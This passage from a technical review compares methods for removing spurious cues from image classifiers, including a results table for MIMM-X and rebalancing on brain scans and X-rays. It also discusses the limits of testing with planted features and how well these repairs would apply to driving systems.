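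*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends the mutual-information method to several confounders at once. In one experiment, the network classified people as young or old from brain scans, after training on data in which age was linked to both sex and the study that supplied the scan. In another, it detected effusions, with sex and age as the confounders. The table gives accuracy.

| Method | Brain scans, reversed links | Brain scans, no links | Effusion, reversed links | Effusion, no links |
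|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 27.2% | 70.2% | 42.6% | 64.0% |
| Rebalancing | 81.9% | 87.3% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| MIMM-X | 82.8% | 82.6% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

MIMM-X was the most stable on brain scans, but rebalancing was almost five points better when age had no link to sex or study. The two were nearly equal on X-rays. Fay and colleagues point out that rebalancing more than tripled the size of the brain-scan training set and so needed more computing. MIMM-X depends on careful weighting of its goals. Without that weighting, its accuracy on brain scans with reversed links was between 33% and 54%. Both methods need every confounder specified in advance.

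### Planted features and unknown ones

In most of these experiments, researchers plant a link and then measure how well a method finds or removes it. A network in a hospital may rely on several features that nobody has identified, and removing one can leave the others in place, as probably happened when DeGrave cropped the markers out of COVID-19 X-rays. Müller and Berens acknowledge that a network can start relying on another cue once it loses the first. A repair that scores 0.85 after removing a planted link with sex could therefore do nothing for a network that also recognises the scanner.

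The strongest reason to test with planted features is that the right answer is known. If a tool finds nothing suspicious in a hospital's network, that result alone doesn't show whether the network is sound or the tool missed a problem. A tool that misses a blurred background in a controlled test is unlikely to be reliable with subtler cues. Researchers can also plant a feature and hide its identity from the people or methods searching for it, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did with their explanations and Vitry and colleagues did with their gradient method. Searches that didn't specify a feature in advance have also found features that nobody planted as a test, such as the padding around aeroplanes that Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered.

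This justifies using planted features to reject bad methods, but not to certify good ones. Planted cues are usually single, strong and easy to label, and researchers often tune their methods on the same few datasets. Vitry and colleagues, for example, chose their threshold using datasets in which they knew the cue, though they then applied it unchanged to CelebA. To show that a repair works on unknown features, developers would have to test the repaired network at hospitals that supplied no data for training or tuning, which they could do without naming the features. They would need more than one such hospital because corrections for unequal errors often fail to carry over between sites.

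### How much of this applies to driving

Most of this evidence comes from medical images and from pictures of faces, birds and digits. None of the studies that compared repair methods used images from a vehicle. The closest equivalents for driving are experiments that each tested one method, such as training a segmentation network on images with objects removed.

Some of the methods would be hard to apply to driving. OSCAR assumes that a given region shows roughly the same thing in every image, which holds for chest images but not for street scenes, where a pedestrian can appear almost anywhere. Most of the repairs also assume one label and one confounder per image. A street scene may contain thirty objects, each with its own surroundings, so rebalancing pedestrians by whether they are at a crosswalk would also change how often parked cars, traffic lights and darkness appear in the training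 data. A planner outputs a path rather than a class label, so a worst-group loss would need groups based on situations, such as a green light after a long stop, which recordings do not label.

Rebalancing would be the natural first repair to test on road segmentation, because existing labels show which scenes contain cars. Developers could train one network on the original street scenes and another on a set balanced between scenes with and without cars, then compare them on unedited photographs of empty streets from a city not in the training data.
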